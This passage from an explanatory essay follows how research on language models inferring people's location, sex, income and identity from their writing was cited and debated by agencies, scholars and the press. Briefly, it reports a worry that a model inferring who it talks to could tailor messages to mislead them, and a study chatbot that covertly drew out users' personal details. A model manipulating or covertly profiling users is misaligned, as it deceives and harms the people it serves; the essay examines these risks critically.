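In July 2024, the US standards institute NIST cited the study in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST warns there that models may correctly infer personal information that was neither in their training data nor disclosed by the user. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, but NIST limited the volume to risks for which it saw existing evidence, so it evidently regarded this one as more than speculation.

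NIST also noted that even a wrong inference can hurt someone, for example by contributing to an unfair decision about them. This problem tends to be easy to miss in accuracy figures. Someone using a model to screen tenants by income would have no easy way to tell which of its guesses were wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, listed inferring private information among the ways malicious actors could abuse AI. Researchers had not found evidence of explicit privacy violations using general-purpose AI, the report added, so concern at that point was based on experiments.

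Other institutions used the study less carefully. *Privacy-Invasive Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models Uncovered*, an undated post from the United Nations University, includes race among the attributes that models can guess and gives GPT-4's accuracy as "between 85 and 95 percent". It also warns that police or intelligence officers could uncover an anonymous commenter's race. All three points appeared in Gizmodo's article, although the post links only to the preprint. The mistake about race had therefore spread from the press to a research institution.

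*Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, by King and Meinhardt at Stanford (2024), cites the ETH study and Wired's article for a sentence about models memorizing personal data and exposing it to other users. The study is about inference, so it doesn't support that claim and would have fit better in the discussion of harm from inference just before it. The sentence is still sound, because the same note lists research that does demonstrate memorization. King used the study correctly the following year, in the review of six companies' privacy policies.

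In June 2025, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization, received a long report titled *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025). The report does not cite the ETH study. Its section on extracting personal data deals with memorized text, as do most of the technical remedies it reviews, such as removing duplicates from training data. Those remedies would not stop a model from recognizing Melbourne from clues in a new comment.

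Barberá and Popa-Fabre also interviewed organizations that build or use language models. These organizations knew about privacy risks such as leaks, re-identification and memorization, but few had a structured way to estimate how likely or serious the risks were. Attribute inference is missing from that list, but this is weak evidence that they were ignoring it, because the questionnaire gave the same three risks as examples.

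*Measuring Privacy Risks*, from the government agency GovTech Singapore, gives some of the most practical advice, though it doesn't mention the study either. It recommends checking whether a text is safe by having a language model act as an attacker and try to infer hidden attributes, even after obvious identifiers have been removed. This is essentially the same test the ETH team ran in its experiment.

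GovTech Singapore also suggests subtracting the success rate an attacker could expect by guessing from the attribute's frequency in the population alone. This would have made the ETH figures easier to interpret. If half the writers were women, GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy for sex on Reddit would be about 48 percentage points better than guessing, while the prying chatbot's 67.9% would be only about 18 points better.

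### From memorization to manipulation

Some researchers thought their own field had been slow to recognize this risk. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, published in October 2025, Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade. They argued that memorization receives far too much attention compared with other dangers, including using language models to infer things about people.

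The count can measure where researchers have put their effort, but not where the most harm occurs, so the claim about harm depends on the authors' judgement. The policy documents fit their complaint fairly well, since the Council of Europe report devotes much more space to memorized text than to inferring facts from someone's writing.

Writers on AI safety worried instead about deception and manipulation. In "Language Models Model Us", a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, the pseudonymous author eggsyntax tested how well GPT-3.5 could infer traits from dating-profile essays. The post's main concern was that a model that can tell who it is talking to could adjust what it says to suit that person, and might mislead them more effectively.

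In this scenario the threat comes from the model itself, while in the ETH study it comes from a person misusing a model. The study's chatbot that drew out personal information is the closest example, but it was following a human's secret instructions to extract facts, not to change anyone's mind. To support the stronger concern, researchers would also have to show that a model uses its inferences to influence people and that messages based on those inferences work better than generic ones.

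Barberá and Popa-Fabre describe a commercial version of the same worry. They argue that people can sometimes notice old-fashioned profiling because it feels like stereotyping, while a system that continually predicts what its users want may leave them feeling understood and helped. Their evidence comes mainly from research on shopping recommendations and simulated behavior, so it better supports the claim that such prediction is improving than the claim that people are losing their autonomy.

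### Was any of this new?

In October 2023, Wired asked two outside computer scientists about the study. Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick of the University of California, San Diego, was not surprised by the results, because other machine-learning models had shown similar abilities. The history of author profiling supports this explanation.

Berg-Kirkpatrick nevertheless thought it significant that anyone could now infer personal details from text with a widely available model. GPT-4 needed only a prompt, whereas specialists had to train older systems on labelled examples.

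People can draw these inferences too, as the study's annotators did, but the work is too slow and expensive for them to profile strangers in bulk. This also answers the reaction in readers' comments that AI is just a tool.

Another winner of the Future of Privacy Forum's award, the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, made a similar argument about public records. These were always open in principle, but few people would go to a government office to read them, and combining them into detailed profiles was practically impossible. That inconvenience protected people's privacy. Old Reddit comments had similar protection until machines could read them easily.

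### How much can a model find out?

Florian Tramèr, the other scientist Wired consulted, also works at ETH Zurich but was not part of the team. Tramèr has co-written some of the best-known research on memorization. He thought the study raised questions about how much people reveal when they expect to be anonymous, but was unsure how much personal information a model could infer.

This doubt was reasonable, but the study could not settle it because it did not measure how often a model could profile a randomly chosen person. Later work has made the answer clearer for age and sex, but not for income or education.

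Li gave a more dramatic example in January 2026, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Anthropic had published anonymous interviews with professionals, including scientists, about how they use AI. Using widely available AI tools, Li matched six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed.

One in four is a worrying rate for interviews that people expected to be anonymous. But scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their names. The same tools might do much worse with interviews of plumbers or nurses. Li was also trying to identify people, while Tramèr asked what a model can infer about them. The result shows that removing names may not be enough when an interview describes something the person has also published, but it isn't a general estimate of how much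 ordinary writing reveals.

### Does a correct guess mean the model has stored the answer?

The main legal objection is that a model's ability to infer a fact about someone should not count as proof that it stores that person's data, as the International Center for Law and Economics argued in 2026. The distinction matters because a company whose model contains personal data may have to correct or delete that data.

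The ETH study made the same distinction and is, if anything, good evidence for ICLE's position. Anyone who cites it to show that GPT-4 contains Reddit users' personal data has misunderstood it.

ICLE also points out that memorization is hard to define, because ordinary documents share so much wording that a passage from the training data can closely resemble one that wasn't in it. Standard tests may also miss leaks that a privacy auditor would care about. The same limitation applies to the ETH team's check, which looked for comments that a model could continue almost word for word. A model might be unable to continue a comment that way and still retain a fact from it in some other form. The check makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the overall result, but it can't rule it out for every guess.

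Anyone who uses a model to profile a person may have legal duties even if the model stores nothing about that person. European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which can include a guess about where they live. King and Meinhardt argue that existing privacy laws apply to systems that make inferences about individuals from data they collect. ICLE's argument is about what the model contains, so it doesn't settle what someone may lawfully do with the model's answers.

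### Can people protect themselves?

Staab and Balunović had recommended awareness and better writing tools to their audience in Washington. Berg-Kirkpatrick similarly suggested to Wired that another model could rewrite a text to disguise personal information.

King and Meinhardt give reasons to doubt remedies that rely on individuals. They draw on Solove's criticism of "privacy self-management", the expectation that people will protect their data by reading notices and exercising their rights. People deal with too many companies to do this, and often don't know who holds their data.

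People also have difficulty hiding clues they haven't noticed. In *Beyond PII* (2026), Synthia Wang and Nick Feamster asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short texts, and then to rewrite the texts to prevent those inferences. The participants did little better than chance at anticipating the inferences, and their rewrites worked in only 28% of cases.

They most often paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text vaguer or more general worked better. The hook-turn comment shows why. Someone can rearrange the sentence, but it will still point to Melbourne until they remove the hook turn. A person who has lived there for years may not realize the phrase is unusual.

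The participants still did better than Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal details from text, but ChatGPT did better than the participants. This supports having a model do the rewriting, but people who use ChatGPT must give OpenAI the text they want to disguise. A model that runs on their own phone would avoid that, and Barberá and Popa-Fabre report that Google began offering small models for download to phones in May 2025. ChatGPT's success doesn't show that a model of that size would rewrite text as well.
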